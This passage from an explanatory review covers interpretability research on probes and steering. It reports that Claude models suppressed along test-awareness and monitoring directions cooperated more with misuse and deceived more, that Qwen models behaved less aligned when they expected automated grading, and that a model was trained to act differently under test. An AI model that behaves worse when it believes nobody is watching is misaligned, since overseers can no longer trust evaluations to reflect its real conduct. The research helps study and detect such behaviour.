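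The usual ranking score changed by at most 0.0058 in these comparisons, so it gave almost no warning. Suppose the threshold is 5 and an update adds 1 to every prompt's score. Harmless prompts that used to score between 4 and 5 now set off the alarm, but the order of the prompts is the same, so the ranking score doesn't change. Raising the threshold to 6 solves the problem. In the nine comparisons of the first phase, Shire and Kim restored the original false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold using harmless prompts that the developer had kept.

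So the direction can still separate harmful from harmless prompts after an update, even though the alarm built on it stops working as intended. This gives some support to the claim that the signal is simple and stable, but a safety team has to check the alarm's threshold as well as the direction.

Smaller technical changes seem to do less damage. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes and varied how many requests the computer processed together and how precisely it stored numbers. The probes were stable overall, but two to nine times more individual verdicts changed than overall accuracy suggested, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. When the probes ran while the model was writing, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because the model had written different text for the probes to classify.

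### Changing an internal signal before release

Developers also intervene on their own models' activations and report the effects in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed a direction linked to recognising tests. It then ran a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, suppressing directions for being tested, being monitored and pretending to be aligned.

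According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, the model then cooperated more often with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Deception, attempts to gain power and self-preservation changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes the effect as "not enormous". longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that the same kind of suppression increased deception more in the later Claude Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said that this needed further work, and had not fully resolved it before release.

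These results are evidence that simple interventions can control behaviour in some of the most capable models of their time. Researchers changed how often the models behaved safely by altering a few directions, without having to trace the circuits involved. But the size of the effect and the kind of behaviour affected differed between models, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another.

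Outsiders can rarely check such findings because they generally cannot examine a commercial model's activations. The company chooses which directions to test and which results to publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself but also invited external testers.

It is also hard to know whether a direction means what its label suggests. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared emotion probes with another model's judgement of the emotion expressed in 450 answers, and the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. Some of the disagreement came from answers that described an emotion without expressing it, and no independent measure could settle which reading was right. A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's statement in the Claude Mythos 5 card that its analyses indicate the model is aware that some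 reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

If suppressing a model's directions for recognising tests increases bad behaviour, there are at least two possible explanations. The suppression may reveal how the model would behave if it believed that nobody was testing it, or it may push the model into some other state that causes bad behaviour by itself. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. This post describes an experiment that contrasted prompts promising automatic grading with prompts promising a human grader, and added the resulting direction to one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. This made the model less aligned. The post suggests that the model may behave like a different character when it expects a machine to grade it.

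Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided this uncertainty by creating a model whose behaviour in real use they already knew. They trained it to add type hints, which are optional notes in code, more often during tests than in ordinary use. Steering then made the model write code during a test as it would in ordinary use. The researchers had calculated the steering direction from the model before this training, so they had not fitted it to the behaviour they wanted to uncover.

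This shows that the method can work when the right answer is known. But a habit of adding type hints is much simpler than a disposition to deceive. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that the effect of steering on harmful behaviour varies between models. Steering Qwen3 to be less aware of tests doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks, but other models responded differently.
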